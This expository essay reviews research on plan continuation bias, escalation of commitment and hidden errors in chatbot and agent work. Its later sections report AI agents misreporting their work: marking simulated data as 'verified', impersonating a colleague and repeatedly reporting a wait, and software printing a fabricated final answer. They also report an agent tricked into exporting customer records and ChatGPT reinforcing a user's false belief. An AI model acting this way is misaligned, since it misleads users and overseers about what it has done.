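Airlines have sometimes created similar incentives. Causse and colleagues report that a now-defunct airline paid passengers a dollar for every minute their flight was late, until one of its crews crashed while trying to land through a thunderstorm.

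Another person's choice can have a similar effect. In *Hierarchy in the cockpit*, student pilots near the end of their training decided whether to land at four levels of risk, either alone or beside a captain who almost always chose to land. Alone, they landed in 57% of moderately risky situations, 34% of highly risky ones and 30% of extremely risky ones, according to The Conversation's *How does the cockpit pecking order impact decision-making during the final approach*. They could evidently tell the levels apart, at least partly. They took more risks with the captain there, and those who saw the captain as more authoritative adapted their decisions more.

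A student pilot may go along with a captain's decision to land for fear of contradicting a superior. The student may also treat the decision as evidence, reasonably assuming that an experienced colleague knows the landing is safe. In that case, the captain's confidence has led the student to misread the situation.

### How a first interpretation absorbs later signs

A person who has settled on an explanation may fit each new sign into it. Véronique De Keyser and David Woods called this a *fixation error*, a failure to revise an assessment as new evidence arrives. The chief officer of the *Royal Majesty* mistook another buoy for the one he was expecting. On Flight 1420, the crew believed they could still land before the storm arrived, and they treated the worsening wind as a reason to change runways and hurry, though it was also a sign that the storm was already there.

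The pilots received the signs in fragments, from the radar, the controller and the view outside. Suppose they get five independent reports, each twice as likely if the storm has reached the airport as if it hasn't. Together, the reports multiply the odds that it has by 2⁵, or 32. A pilot who considers each report separately, decides that it proves little and forgets it will never more than double the odds. Dismukes notes that the wind-shear alert alone contained nine pieces of information, while people can hold about seven in working memory.

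People also tend to stop looking once they have enough evidence for an explanation. *Error Types and Related Error Detection Processes in the Aviation Domain* (Alexander, 1998) reviews an experiment in which Van Eekhout and Rouse gave 36 marine engineers faults to deal with in a simulated supertanker control room. The engineers made 86 errors. In about a quarter of these, they misidentified the fault, and in another 13% they formed a theory before they had finished observing the system. They tended to act on supporting evidence without looking for anything that might contradict their theory.

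People notice slips more easily than mistaken beliefs. In a 1984 study that Alexander also reviews, Allwood asked 16 people to think aloud as they solved statistics problems. They caught 87% of their errors in carrying out a method but only 52% of their errors in choosing one.

The psychologist Abigail Sellen gave a reason for this difference. Someone who presses the wrong button gets a result they didn't intend, but someone who has misunderstood the problem may press the button they meant to, so the action itself gives them no reason for doubt. They can find the error only if its later consequences differ from what they expected.

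Woods reported in 1984 that operators in simulated nuclear power plant emergencies caught about half of their errors in carrying out actions, but none of their own misdiagnoses. Only people new to the situation noticed the misdiagnoses.

Alexander found something similar in aviation incident reports. Pilots had trouble detecting their own mistaken intentions, and in most cases an air traffic controller had to step in. The reports may exaggerate the difference, because pilots who corrected a slip themselves probably had no incident to report. Also, many of the mistakes were misunderstandings with controllers about what a pilot had permission to do, which controllers were well placed to notice.

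A fresh observer may have two advantages, which are hard to separate. They haven't spent the past hour building an explanation, and they often have different information. A controller, for example, has a separate radar display. The captain of the *Royal Majesty* had both advantages when he came to the bridge and found Nantucket on a longer-range radar. A newcomer who reads the same screen as the crew and hears their explanation first may adopt it.

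### Continuing usually ends in a safe landing

One could object that these accidents prove very little about pilots' judgement, because accident reports leave out the crews who continued and landed safely.

Many crews continue an approach when the signs turn against it. Causse and colleagues cite a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study of 2,000 approaches in thunderstorm conditions, in which two in three crews kept going. Dismukes cites an analysis of 16,000 airline approaches. In about 1% of them, or about 160, the aircraft came in too fast or too high and landed without ever becoming stable. He also points out that other crews often make the same decision as the accident crew, with the same information, and land without an accident.

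Orasanu and Martin accept part of the objection. They identified the causes of error from accident reports, so they already knew that something had gone wrong, and they say it is still an open question whether anyone could identify the same errors in flights that ended well.

A decision can be bad even if it nearly always turns out well. Suppose a go-around costs $5,000 and an accident costs $500 million. Continuing the approach is worthwhile only if it adds less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of an accident. If the added risk is 1 in 2,000, continuing is a serious mistake, even though 1,999 crews in 2,000 will land without an accident. A pilot could make 1,000 such landings and still have a 61% chance of never having an accident. These numbers are invented, but they show why pilots can't judge a small risk from their own safe landings.

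Success may make the problem worse. Berman and Dismukes think that every safe landing from a poor approach makes the next one seem less risky, and that the habit can spread until it becomes normal practice. Pilots may also judge other people's decisions by their results, and so take a lucky escape as a sign of good judgement. PsyPost's *Cognitive psychology research suggests pilots could be learning the wrong lessons* describes an experiment in which 142 pilots read about flights that began with the same doubtful decision to take off but ended safely, in a close call or in a crash. The pilots rated the decision and its risk.

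The simulator experiments partly avoid the objection. Wiegmann and Goh ended every flight before anything could go wrong and compared the pilots' decisions with a fixed weather minimum, so a bad outcome could not influence the count. Twenty-two of 32 pilots continued in weather below the minimum. However, they were in no physical danger and might have been more careful in a real aircraft.

Even this doesn't quite show a bias towards an existing plan, which would mean that pilots demand stronger evidence to abandon a plan than to reject the same plan when it was new. Researchers could test for this by showing the same weather to pilots already on their way and to pilots who had not yet chosen a route, but none of these experiments did so. The pilots who continued may simply have been poor judges of visibility, and might have made the same mistake before take-off.

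The term "plan continuation bias" can also make an accident seem better explained than it is. In September 2024, an Envoy Air crew landed on the wrong runway at Chicago O'Hare, and US investigators attributed this to plan continuation bias, according to FlightGlobal. The crew first planned for runway 27R, was then told to expect 9L, later expected 10R, and was finally assigned 10C. Because the crew had already changed its plan several times, a general reluctance to change plans cannot be the whole explanation.

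### Plans that a machine carries out

In the weather experiments, no machine had recommended the plan, which failed because conditions changed. The landing instrument in Causse's study was ambiguous but didn't give wrong advice. These studies are therefore only indirect evidence about people who follow a route planner or an AI agent. The findings on fixation seem the most likely to apply, because an agent's user also has to combine scattered signs. Snowballing workload is less relevant to someone who has plenty of time to check a chatbot's answer.

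In a 2003 paper, Muthard and Wickens studied how people monitor and revise flight plans with automation and under high workload. Causse and colleagues cite it for the idea that pilots may suffer from *change blindness* to the weather, meaning that they fail to notice a change in something they can see. Better judgement would not help these pilots, because they have neither misinterpreted the change nor chosen to ignore it.

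Nikolic and Sarter (2007), in *Flight Deck Disturbance Management*, watched 12 airline pilots deal with three difficult automation problems during a one-hour simulator flight. Each flew with a second pilot who worked for the researchers. The pilots often noticed a problem late and seldom tried to work out its cause, partly because they were short of time and partly because they didn't know enough about the system. Many used an inefficient general-purpose remedy, and they relied heavily on the automation to deal with the consequences.

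When an aircraft or a ship is heading somewhere dangerous, as the *Rosco Poplar* was, it can be wise to correct the course without diagnosing the error. But someone who does this may go back to trusting the same faulty source. Leaving the recovery to the automation is also risky if the automation is at fault.

More time would not always have produced a correct diagnosis. An *automation surprise* occurs when the automation does something other than what the crew expects. In *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe gave airline pilots written descriptions of aircraft doing something unexpected and asked them to list as many explanations as they could. They analysed 178 questionnaires.

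| What the aircraft did | Pilots whose explanations were all acceptable |
|---|---|
| Overshot the radio beam leading to the runway after a sharp turn | 83% |
| Kept climbing after the pilot set a new, lower altitude | 49% |
| Flew straight ahead after take-off although the pilot had selected a turn | 48% |
| Failed to join the approach to a new runway that the pilot had entered | 29% |
| Missed the required altitudes during a programmed descent | 21% |

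The paper's abstract gives the range as 19% to 86%, but 19 and 86 match the pilot counts in its table, not the percentages. Some other pilots gave both good and bad explanations, including 18% of those who considered the programmed descent.

Pilots gave the best explanations when the automation had the same difficulty they would have had. For example, a person flying by hand would also overshoot the beam after turning too sharply. To explain the missed altitudes, however, a pilot has to know how the flight computer calculates a descent, and the computer doesn't display those calculations. Neither rank nor flying hours predicted who gave better explanations, although the captains averaged 10,854 hours and the first officers 2,418.

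In all five cases, the automation was working as designed. If properly working automation often surprises pilots, a surprise is only weak evidence that something has gone wrong. A pilot who can't explain the ordinary surprises will struggle to recognise one caused by a real fault, and may dismiss it as another quirk.

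## How past investment and responsibility delay withdrawal

The driver on the way to the ferry kept to the planner's route for ten minutes after concluding that the planner was wrong. Psychologists usually study this last delay by telling people that a project is failing and asking whether they want to put more money into it. In most of these experiments the participants chose the project themselves, so the findings apply to people following a machine only if people still tend to continue when the machine made the choice.

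### Staw's two investments

The psychologist Barry Staw started this line of research in 1976 with an experiment on 240 business students, who played a financial executive at a company whose profits were falling. Half of them read ten years of figures for two divisions and chose which one would get $10 million for research and development. Staw had them write their names on each page of the case materials to make them feel responsible. The other half read that a predecessor had made the decision.

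All the students then learned how the division had done over the next five years. Some read that it had recovered, others that it had kept declining. Finally, the students split another $20 million between the two divisions.

*Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (Barkett, Long and Kröger, 2025) gave the same task to o4-mini, an OpenAI language model since overtaken by newer ones, in 500 trials per condition. The table shows how much of the $20 million went to the division that had received the first investment.

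| Who made the first investment | How the division did | Staw's students | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| The participant | Badly | $13.1 million | $4.7 million |
| A predecessor | Badly | $9.4 million | $5.2 million |
| The participant | Well | $9.2 million | $14.4 million |
| A predecessor | Well | $8.4 million | $14.2 million |

The $13.1 million isn't necessarily a mistake, because the case doesn't establish how much a struggling division should get, and new products may be what it needs. The comparison with $9.4 million is more informative, because the division had done equally badly whoever had chosen it. The model backed whichever division was doing better, and it made little difference who had chosen first.

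Other researchers have had trouble repeating Staw's result. Białek and colleagues (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, tested 365 people and found no escalation. Their participants put more money into the more promising project, as o4-mini did. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), whose analysis plan was published in advance, found partial support for the effect of responsibility. FORRT's page on Staw's original paper, *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, lists one failed replication (by Białek and colleagues) and one with mixed results. Responsibility probably matters in some settings, but Staw's experiment alone is weak evidence that it does.

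### Money spent and work left to do

*Sunk costs* are money, time or effort that nobody can get back. They shouldn't affect a decision about what to do next, but they often seem to. *A Meta-Analysis of the Sunk Cost Effect on Project Escalation* (Wang and Keil, 2005) combined 20 experiments and found a large effect. It was stronger for information technology projects, which are closer to the work people give AI agents than new consumer products are. The effect also varied between experiments more than chance differences between participants could explain.

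Most such experiments ask people what they would do with imaginary money, which may greatly affect the results. *Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions* (2023) describes a 2020 experiment by Negrini and colleagues that compared imaginary with real money. People who had already invested more were more inclined to continue when the money was imaginary, but less inclined when it was real. Responsibility for the first investment made no difference to what people did with real money, perhaps because they had made that investment without knowing its cost or its chance of success. Simulated flights don't show a simple sunk-cost effect either, since pilots who met bad weather early continued further than those who met it late.

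People may also delay withdrawal because the work seems nearly complete. This effect is hard to separate from that of sunk costs, because a project that has used up most of its budget usually has little left to do. Continuing near the end can also be sensible. Suppose a $10 million project has a 10% chance of earning $20 million, so finishing it is worth $2 million on average. The company should stop if it still has $5 million to spend, but finish if it has only $1 million left to spend, even though it would already have spent $9 million.

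This reasoning works only if the estimate of the remaining work is right. A route planner set to the wrong village will still show the minutes to arrival falling, and an agent that has misunderstood its task may report that it has finished 18 of 20 steps. Both figures come from the system whose guidance is in doubt, so they are no evidence that the user is close to the goal.

The largest attempt to compare the causes, a 2012 meta-analysis by Dustin Sleesman and colleagues, found that people's preference for the option they chose had only a small effect, too small to account for the effect of responsibility. This addresses an old worry about Staw's design, that people who choose a division presumably like it better than the alternative and may reinvest for that reason, not because they feel responsible.

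A comparison found no difference in escalation between studies in which participants actually made the first decision and studies that told them to imagine they had made it. If responsibility drives people to persist, actually making the decision should have led to more escalation than imagining it.

### What the rival explanations predict about machine advice

Staw's own explanation was *self-justification*. Withdrawing means admitting that the first decision was bad, so people persist to protect their opinion of themselves. On this account, a person should find it easier to abandon a plan that a machine chose, because they have less to defend. But an employee who persuaded a sceptical department to buy an AI agent still has their own decision to defend, even if the agent planned every step of the failing project.

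Others explain escalation with *prospect theory*, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people weigh gains and losses. It holds that each additional loss hurts less than the one before, so people in trouble will gamble to get back to where they started. Suppose a driver on the wrong road can turn round and arrive 60 minutes late. Alternatively, they can press on and hope for a link road. They have a 50% chance of finding one and arriving on time, but otherwise they will be 125 minutes late. Pressing on means an average delay of 62.5 minutes, which is slightly worse than turning round. In a common version of the theory, however, the pain of a loss grows with its size raised to the power 0.88:

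turning round: 60^0.88 = 36.7

pressing on: 0.5 × 125^0.88 = 35.0

Pressing on feels a little better to a driver who still hopes to be on time. A driver who has already accepted being an hour late sees pressing on as an even chance of gaining 60 minutes or losing another 65. Most people would refuse that bet, because losses affect them more than gains of the same size. Prospect theory therefore predicts that the choice depends on whether the driver still hopes to be on time, and not on whether the driver or the planner chose the road.

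If people persist because they want to finish what they have started, they should find it hardest to stop when they are close to the end. This should hold whether or not they chose the route, and however much time they have already lost.

These accounts are compatible. The employee with the agent might want to protect their reputation, recover the lost week and finish the job.

### A poker game with two computer advisers

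The 2023 paper on reinvestment tested the effect of responsibility with real money by having a computer make the first decision in some rounds. In its second experiment, 49 people at a German university each played 150 rounds of a simplified poker game. They could see their own cards, the computer opponent's cards and three of the five shared cards. They began each round with 150 points. Paying 50 revealed the fourth shared card, and paying the other 100 revealed the fifth and settled the round. A winner received 300 points, a loser received nothing, and someone who quit after the first payment kept the remaining 100.

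Leaving out ties, which were rare, the second payment was worth making if

300 × (1 − probability of losing) > 100

which means that a player should have continued whenever the probability of losing was below two-thirds.

In a third of the rounds, participants decided on the first payment themselves. In the rest, one of two computer advisers decided for them. The adviser called "Random" paid half the time, regardless of the cards. "Maximize" paid only if the participant's chance of at least a tie was higher than their chance of losing. Participants knew how both advisers worked, and they always decided on the second payment themselves.

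With the same chance of losing, participants were most likely to continue if they had made the first payment themselves, less likely if Maximize had made it and least likely if Random had. Who had paid shouldn't have mattered, since the cards were on the table. If participants would continue half the time after Random had paid for a hand they had said beforehand they would not play, then according to the paper's statistical model, they would continue with it about 63% of the time if Maximize had paid and about 85% of the time if they themselves had paid. A third experiment, with 80 people online, found the same order but smaller differences.

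This is the best evidence here that people withdraw more readily when a machine made the first decision. Participants stayed in too many bad hands after making the payments themselves, but they also quit too many good hands after a computer made them. Someone who abandons an agent's plan at the first setback may likewise be giving up on a good plan.

Preferences may still explain part of the result. Before playing, participants said whether they would invest in each hand, and responsibility mattered even after the researchers controlled for these answers. But a yes-or-no answer doesn't show how strong a preference was. Someone who said no to two hands may have found one of them nearly good enough, and would have been more likely to change their mind and invest in that one during the game.

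The third experiment also tested prospect theory. Half the participants saw their points as gains from zero, and the other half saw them as losses from a full balance, though the payouts were identical. People who saw losses were more likely to continue, mainly in rounds where a computer had made the first payment, and particularly with bad hands. So a display that tracks the user's losses might reduce the advantage of not having made the decision oneself.

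Companies can also separate the two decisions by giving the second to another person, as Staw and his colleague Jerry Ross recommended. Dunegan tested this idea in a working organisation instead of a laboratory and found conditional support for it. The results did not support another of Staw and Ross's recommendations, reducing the risk that a project's failure poses.

### Making "stop" something to do

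The wording of a choice can also affect whether people withdraw. In *When Action-Inaction Framing Leads to Higher Escalation of Commitment*, Feldman and Wong (2018) asked people to imagine running a project to hide aircraft from radar. The project had spent $5 million of its $10 million budget when another firm launched a better product. One version described authorising more money as "taking action" and letting the project end as "taking no action". The other described stopping the work as "taking action" and letting it continue as "taking no action". Participants rated their willingness to continue from 0 to 100.

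| Experiment | Participants | Continuing was the action | Stopping was the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Students in Hong Kong | 57.2 | 39.8 |
| 2 | Americans online | 53.5 | 45.0 |
| 3 | Americans online | 49.5 | 38.9 |
| 4 | Students in Hong Kong | 54.3 | 44.0 |

Across the four experiments, the standardised difference was *d* = 0.37. A person who read the first version would be more willing to continue than a person who read the second about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. The difference in the second experiment was not statistically significant on its own. The difference in the fourth became significant only after participants imagined how they would feel if their decision succeeded or failed, and the table gives the figures from after that exercise.

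Feldman and Wong think bad news makes people want to do something, whatever it is. They build on an earlier experiment in which participants read about two football coaches whose teams both lost. Only one of the coaches had changed the line-up before the match, and 78% of participants thought he would regret the loss more. When participants read that both teams had also lost their previous match, only 31% thought so.

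The two versions of the radar project differed in more than their labels. In the version where stopping was the action, the company had already set aside the whole budget, and in the first experiment stopping would also have violated a long-term commitment. People were less reluctant to stop in this version, even though these differences should have made them more reluctant.

In two of the experiments, a third group read a version that labeled neither option as an action. Most assumed that the project would continue if they did nothing and that stopping it would require action. About half thought that continuing would require action. Their willingness to continue was closer to that of the people who could "take action" to stop.

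Route planners and long-running agents also continue unless the user intervenes. These results suggest that this default makes stopping easier for users who already know that things are going badly. A prompt to click "Continue" could make stopping harder, because continuing would become a way to respond to the bad news. But such a prompt also protects users who have noticed nothing or have left the room, because the agent waits for an answer.

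A designer could keep that protection and still present stopping as an action, by labelling the button "Stop and check the files" instead of "Cancel". Feldman and Wong used a single imaginary business project throughout, so it is only a guess that this would work with agents.

### When continuing is a reasonable choice

In 1987, Michael Bowen objected that researchers were too quick to call persistence an error, because feedback is often ambiguous and a person who continues may be facing a dilemma. Schultze and colleagues (2012) agree that results in a typical case are disappointing but not bad enough to make withdrawal the obvious choice. They add that outside the laboratory, people can usually look for more information, such as sales forecasts or expert advice, before deciding.

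The objection works well against a simple reading of Staw's experiment, since nobody can calculate how much the declining division should have received. It also applies to the average ratings in Feldman and Wong's experiments, because a 50 on their scale could be a sound judgement about a project with an uncertain future.

Ambiguity is a less convincing explanation of the differences between groups. An ambiguous balance sheet is equally ambiguous whoever made the first investment, and a choice between funding a project and ending it shouldn't depend much on which option includes the words "take action". The poker game had little ambiguity, because players could in principle work out their chance of losing from the cards, yet they still continued too often with bad hands. Ambiguity may make many real decisions to persist reasonable, but it can't explain all of these results.

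According to *Information load in escalation situations* (2020), additional information after bad results reduces escalation up to a point, then increases it. Perhaps a person with a lot to read can always find something encouraging. An agent that produces pages of progress notes could cause this problem.

Users of AI agents face a real dilemma when they see an error, because agents often repair their own mistakes. In the recordings that Duan, Jia and colleagues studied, they recovered from about half of them. Suppose an agent eventually repairs half of its errors and makes 80% of those repairs within five minutes. When an error appears, there is a 50% chance that the agent will fix it, so waiting a little may be wise if the error does no harm in the meantime. If five minutes pass without a repair, the chance that one will ever come is

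0.10 / (0.10 + 0.50) = 17%

These invented numbers show how to tell a reasonable wait from escalation. After five minutes, the user has invested more time in the agent's attempt and has much less reason to expect it to succeed. If the user becomes more determined to wait because of those lost five minutes, they are escalating because of sunk cost.

### Does an AI's advice make it easier to stop?

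The poker experiments suggest that it might, but they differ from ordinary use of AI in two ways. Participants never agreed to the advisers' first payments, whereas someone who asks a chatbot for a plan and adopts it has made a decision. The advisers also had nothing more to offer after the first payment, while a route planner keeps giving directions and a chatbot will usually defend or revise its plan if asked.

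Continued advice can give people a reason to persist. Schultze and Schulz-Hardt found in three experiments that people facing a potentially failing project followed experts' advice. They note that information from real experts often favours continuing, partly because some experts want to influence the decision. A chatbot may also favour continuing, because it still misunderstands the problem. A user who treats each endorsement as new evidence will become more confident without learning anything.

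Responsibility, too, can either speed up or delay withdrawal. *Managerial advice-taking*, by Aschauer, Sohn and Hirsch, concluded that when managers take advice from people or algorithms, sharing responsibility matters more to them than making accurate decisions. A manager who can blame an algorithm for a bad plan has less need to defend it. But the same manager may hesitate to overrule the algorithm, because they would share the blame if they followed its advice and the plan failed, but would bear all of it if they overruled the advice and were wrong.

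Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* describes a study in which more than 1,300 teachers saw an essay or other piece of work with an unfairly harsh grade. They were significantly less likely to correct the grade if they believed an AI, rather than a person, had given it. PsyPost reports that the teachers saw the harsh AI as technically able and responsible, and that this perception explained more than half of the effect. When the AI graded too leniently, they thought less of it and stepped in.

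The teachers had invested nothing in the grade, so this wasn't escalation of commitment, but it counts against the idea that people always find a machine's decisions easier to reverse. It also suggests that the kind of error matters. Users might follow a demanding AI plan for longer than a careless-looking one because they mistake its difficulty for rigour.

Liel and Zalmanson (2025), in *Turning Off Your Better Judgment*, propose that people also conform to algorithms because organisations and society treat them as legitimate authorities. If so, a user might privately conclude that the advice is wrong and follow it anyway. Even with better evidence of the error, this user would need to know that their employer allows them to overrule the system before they stopped following it.

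Sunk costs can still influence people when a machine did the work. *Behavioral Evidence for Waste-Free, Personal and Interpersonal, Sunk Cost Effects* reports that people can persist because of what someone else has invested. A user could likewise persist because an agent has already worked for six hours, especially if a colleague's budget paid for it.

When several agents share a task, the user also has to decide which of them to stop using. Parakh and Feigh (2026) studied this in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human–AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, using a game in which the results of decisions arrived late. They describe people's assignment of blame as biased. A person who blames the wrong agent may stop following sound guidance and keep following the agent that caused the error.

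None of these experiments followed people who adopted a course on an AI's recommendation, saw it begin to fail, and had to decide whether to continue while the AI still recommended it. A good test would vary both who chose the course and whether the adviser kept supporting it. The poker results suggest that people could find it easier to withdraw from a course they did not choose themselves, while the work on expert advice suggests that an adviser's continued support could delay withdrawal.

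An AI adviser might also recommend stopping. In another of Barkett and colleagues' studies, o4-mini advised an executive who wanted to reinvest in a division that had done badly, and it supported the plan in none of 500 trials. But when the executive proposed moving the money to the other division instead, o4-mini supported that plan in only 12.6% of trials. It may therefore have favored splitting the money over either plan, as it had when it made the investments itself.

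The model was also easy to push towards escalation. When it played an executive who had championed a failing division for two decades, it gave the division an average of 69% of a new $50 million budget. The character's stock options depended on that division, so self-interest could explain part of this allocation. When two copies of the model discussed an investment as equals, they chose escalation in 99% of trials, compared with 46% when one copy decided and the other only advised. Asking a second copy of the same model whether to stop is therefore a poor substitute for an independent check.

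BIT's *How can LLMs reduce our own biases* (2025) tested AI help on people instead. In an online experiment with 3,793 adults in Britain and the United States, AI help significantly reduced the effect of sunk costs on a hypothetical choice between meeting rooms. The participants had little at stake, and the AI was not defending its own plan.

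## How errors stay hidden in chatbot conversations and agent runs

Careless work by a person often has visible signs, such as spelling mistakes, gaps or a hesitant tone, and readers use these to decide what to check. Chatbots and agents write wrong answers as fluently as right ones, which removes most of those cues. The invented references in Deloitte's report, for example, looked like real ones.

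An agent also does much more than a GPS receiver before anyone looks at its work, and it may base dozens of steps on an early mistake. A user who raises a doubt with a chatbot can get a detailed argument that nothing is wrong, whereas the *Royal Majesty*'s GPS receiver could not give the officers an explanation for the lights on the horizon.

### Code that passed its checks

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested how well people catch errors in work that looks finished. They gave 36 people six short Python programming tasks. In each task, a coding agent wrote a function directly into the participant's file. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. They could submit the function only after it passed a set of automated checks, and the instructions warned them that these checks covered only basic functionality.

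The tasks came in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent wrote one correct function, one with a silent defect that passed the checks, and one with a visible failure, where the checks failed and a comment explained the problem. The order varied between participants.

One task was to add up gym members' bills. The silent defect made the program ignore refunds instead of subtracting them, so a member who paid $50 and got a full refund still had a total of $50. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but testing a charge with an equal refund would. In another task, the program merged back-to-back classes in the same room because it treated a class starting at 10:00 as overlapping with one that ended at 10:00.

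Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results (39%). In 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect remained (79%), they rated their confidence that the function met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence in the first round was 4.30 for fixed defects and 4.12 for unfixed ones, so it was almost no help in deciding when to look again.

The researchers used participants' messages, tests and edits to work out how far each of the 43 unsuccessful attempts got.

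| Where the attempt stopped | Tasks |
|---|---|
| The participant relied on the required checks alone | 6 |
| The participant made only general checks, such as rerunning the example or asking the agent to check its code | 23 |
| The participant tested for a plausible but different problem | 5 |
| The participant produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| The participant recognised the defect but did not manage to fix it | 4 |

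Most of these participants did look for errors, but their checks couldn't have found the one that was there. The required checks passed whether the code was correct or silently wrong, so a pass had a likelihood ratio of 1 and gave no evidence about silent defects. Repeating the supplied example could be just as uninformative. Participants may still have felt more certain with each success.

A driver on the wrong road will pass road signs just by driving on, but the participants had to read the code closely or think of a test that would expose the defect. One noticed that the supplied example never mixed uppercase and lowercase letters, tried mixing them, and saw the program fail.

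Programmers with more skill fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference to how many defects people fixed, although it does change how people approve and interrupt an agent's work.

Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes where they didn't. This doesn't mean that five more minutes would have exposed the other defects, because the longer time includes fixing the code, and someone who sees a strange result has a reason to keep working. Participants fixed the billing task's defect most often (75%), even though that task took the least time on average. They fixed the timetable task's defect least often (8%), and that task took about two and a half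 minutes longer.

People who fixed a defect also spent more of their time not typing, 62% compared with 43%, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Software that measured attention by keystrokes could therefore mistake careful users for inattentive ones. The researchers also recorded eye movements and heart rate, but neither reliably showed when someone was about to miss a defect.

After the first round, participants saw how well their three solutions had performed. They fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second. They were no more likely to make extra checks in the second round, but they recognised more of the defects. One participant said that failing a task they had felt sure about made them suspect a trap and check more thoroughly. Everyone received feedback between the rounds, so practice with the interface could explain some of the improvement.

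These were short exercises with planted errors, and one participant said the tasks felt too unimportant to deserve much effort. People may check more carefully when a mistake would affect their own project, but real projects are also larger and harder to check.

### One success after a visible failure

Overall, a visible failure did not make participants more suspicious of what the agent wrote next. They fixed 39% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure in the same round and 40% of those that came after it.

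But timing may matter. Participants fixed the silent defect in 12 of 24 tasks (50%) when it came straight after the visible failure, and in 1 of 11 (9%) when a correct task came in between. A single success seems to have been enough to make people relax again.

This would be an important result if it held up, but the second group had only six people. The groups also had different mixes of tasks, and some defects were far easier to find than others. The difference remained after Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for task difficulty, but they still call it suggestive.

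The counts are also slightly inconsistent. A rate of 40% in 35 tasks means 14 fixed defects, but 12 and 1 add up to 13. If the missing one belongs to the smaller group, its rate rises from 9% to 18%. Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small samples, would then give a p-value of about 0.14, so chance could easily explain the difference. A larger experiment should test whether alertness fades after one correct result before anyone relies on the idea.

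### Early mistakes in long agent runs

Each programming task involved a single function, so participants saw the agent's work soon after it went wrong. In a longer job, the agent may build on its mistake many times before anyone sees the result.

In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) traced errors through 95 failed runs of six systems in which several AI agents work together, mostly to answer research questions. For each run, they identified the earliest error that led to the failure and looked for later evidence that contradicted it. In the 88 runs from the larger of their two collections, the median error occurred 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between the error and the failed result was 67% of the run.

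The gap ends at the final output or where the run stopped, so it measures how long an error persisted. A person watching the run might have noticed the error sooner.

In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed. The agents acted on this evidence in only seven runs. In 41 runs, an agent received the evidence but never mentioned it, and in 19, an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One agent assigned to verify a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

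An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response completely removed the error. Typically, the agents made a new plan that changed their next action but kept the false belief behind it. The plan then led them back to the same problem.

In an example from another collection, an agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where some code was. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner" instead of finding Turner in the company chat, then sent the question to someone else and waited. For the remaining 81 turns, it reported that it was still waiting for a reply. A user who glanced at any one of these updates would have had little reason to worry, because colleagues are often slow to answer.

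Late detection also makes errors harder to undo. Restoring the agents to the point just before the error would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the error came from something like the plan or the task description, so the agents would probably have repeated it.

These percentages are rough. An AI model, Claude, did the annotation, and the researchers did not measure how often people would agree with it. Claude placed the start of the error within one step of the mistake a human chose as decisive in 59% of the runs where the researchers could compare the two. The collections date from 2025, so newer agents may do better. All 95 runs failed, so they leave out the errors that agents repair themselves.

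In 26 of 58 runs of the agent system Magentic-One, a content filter caused a crash partway through. In 25 of these, the surrounding software then printed a "final answer" that no agent had produced. A user could have seen from the crash that something had gone wrong, but the printed answer hid the failure. These counts come from a simple text search and don't depend on the AI's judgement.

### Errors nobody noticed and errors nobody could stop

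The agents in those failed runs worked in test environments, where their mistakes harmed nobody. The best collection of mistakes that affected real people is the 695 incidents that Wang and colleagues sorted into 12 types of failure. Two types are relevant here: errors that nobody noticed in time, and visible errors that nobody had a chance to stop.

The researchers searched 3,754 records in two public repositories of AI incidents for those involving agents, defined broadly enough to include chatbots. They screened 950 candidates against the news reports and other sources behind them. Two of the researchers developed the types from a random 200 incidents and revised them over more than 16 rounds. The two then coded 139 incidents independently and agreed well, scoring between 0.74 and 0.93 for the different types on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

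They also divided the incidents by autonomy. In low-autonomy incidents, a person took part each time the system contributed something, while in high-autonomy incidents the agent acted alone between points of human involvement.

| | Low autonomy (453 incidents) | High autonomy (242 incidents) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody noticed the error in time | 114 (25%) | 38 (16%) |
| The error was visible, but there was no chance to stop it | 6 (1%) | 54 (22%) |

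More careful checking could have helped in many of the incidents in the first row. For example, an agent from the company Lovable wrote a login check that blocked authorized users and admitted unauthorized ones. Nobody noticed, and more than 170 applications went out with the flaw, though anyone who had tried to get in without permission would have found it.

In the second row, a more attentive user might have made no difference. A request that looked like routine administration tricked an agent at a financial services firm into exporting 45,000 customer records. Nobody had to approve the export, and the system logged it only after the data had left, so there was nothing to detect until it was too late to stop it.

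A plausible reason for the difference between the columns is that a chatbot's wrong answer usually does harm only when someone acts on it, which gives them time to check, whereas an agent that deletes or sends something has already acted. But Wang and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions from the sizes of these counts. The high-autonomy incidents are mostly more recent, and journalists may prefer to report dramatic deletions over dull mistakes.

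The collection also leaves out many cases. The researchers read a sample of 280 records that their search had passed over and found 23 that belonged in the collection. At that rate, the search missed about 230 incidents, roughly a quarter of all the relevant ones in the two repositories. All 23 fit the existing types, so the types seem to cover the subject well.

### Allan Brooks and ChatGPT

Errors in conversations can last for weeks, even when the user keeps asking whether something is wrong. Allan Brooks, a recruiter in Ontario, spent most of May 2025 believing that he and ChatGPT had discovered a revolutionary kind of mathematics. *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026) tells the story with dated messages from their conversation, which ran to more than a million words (Fortune, 2025).

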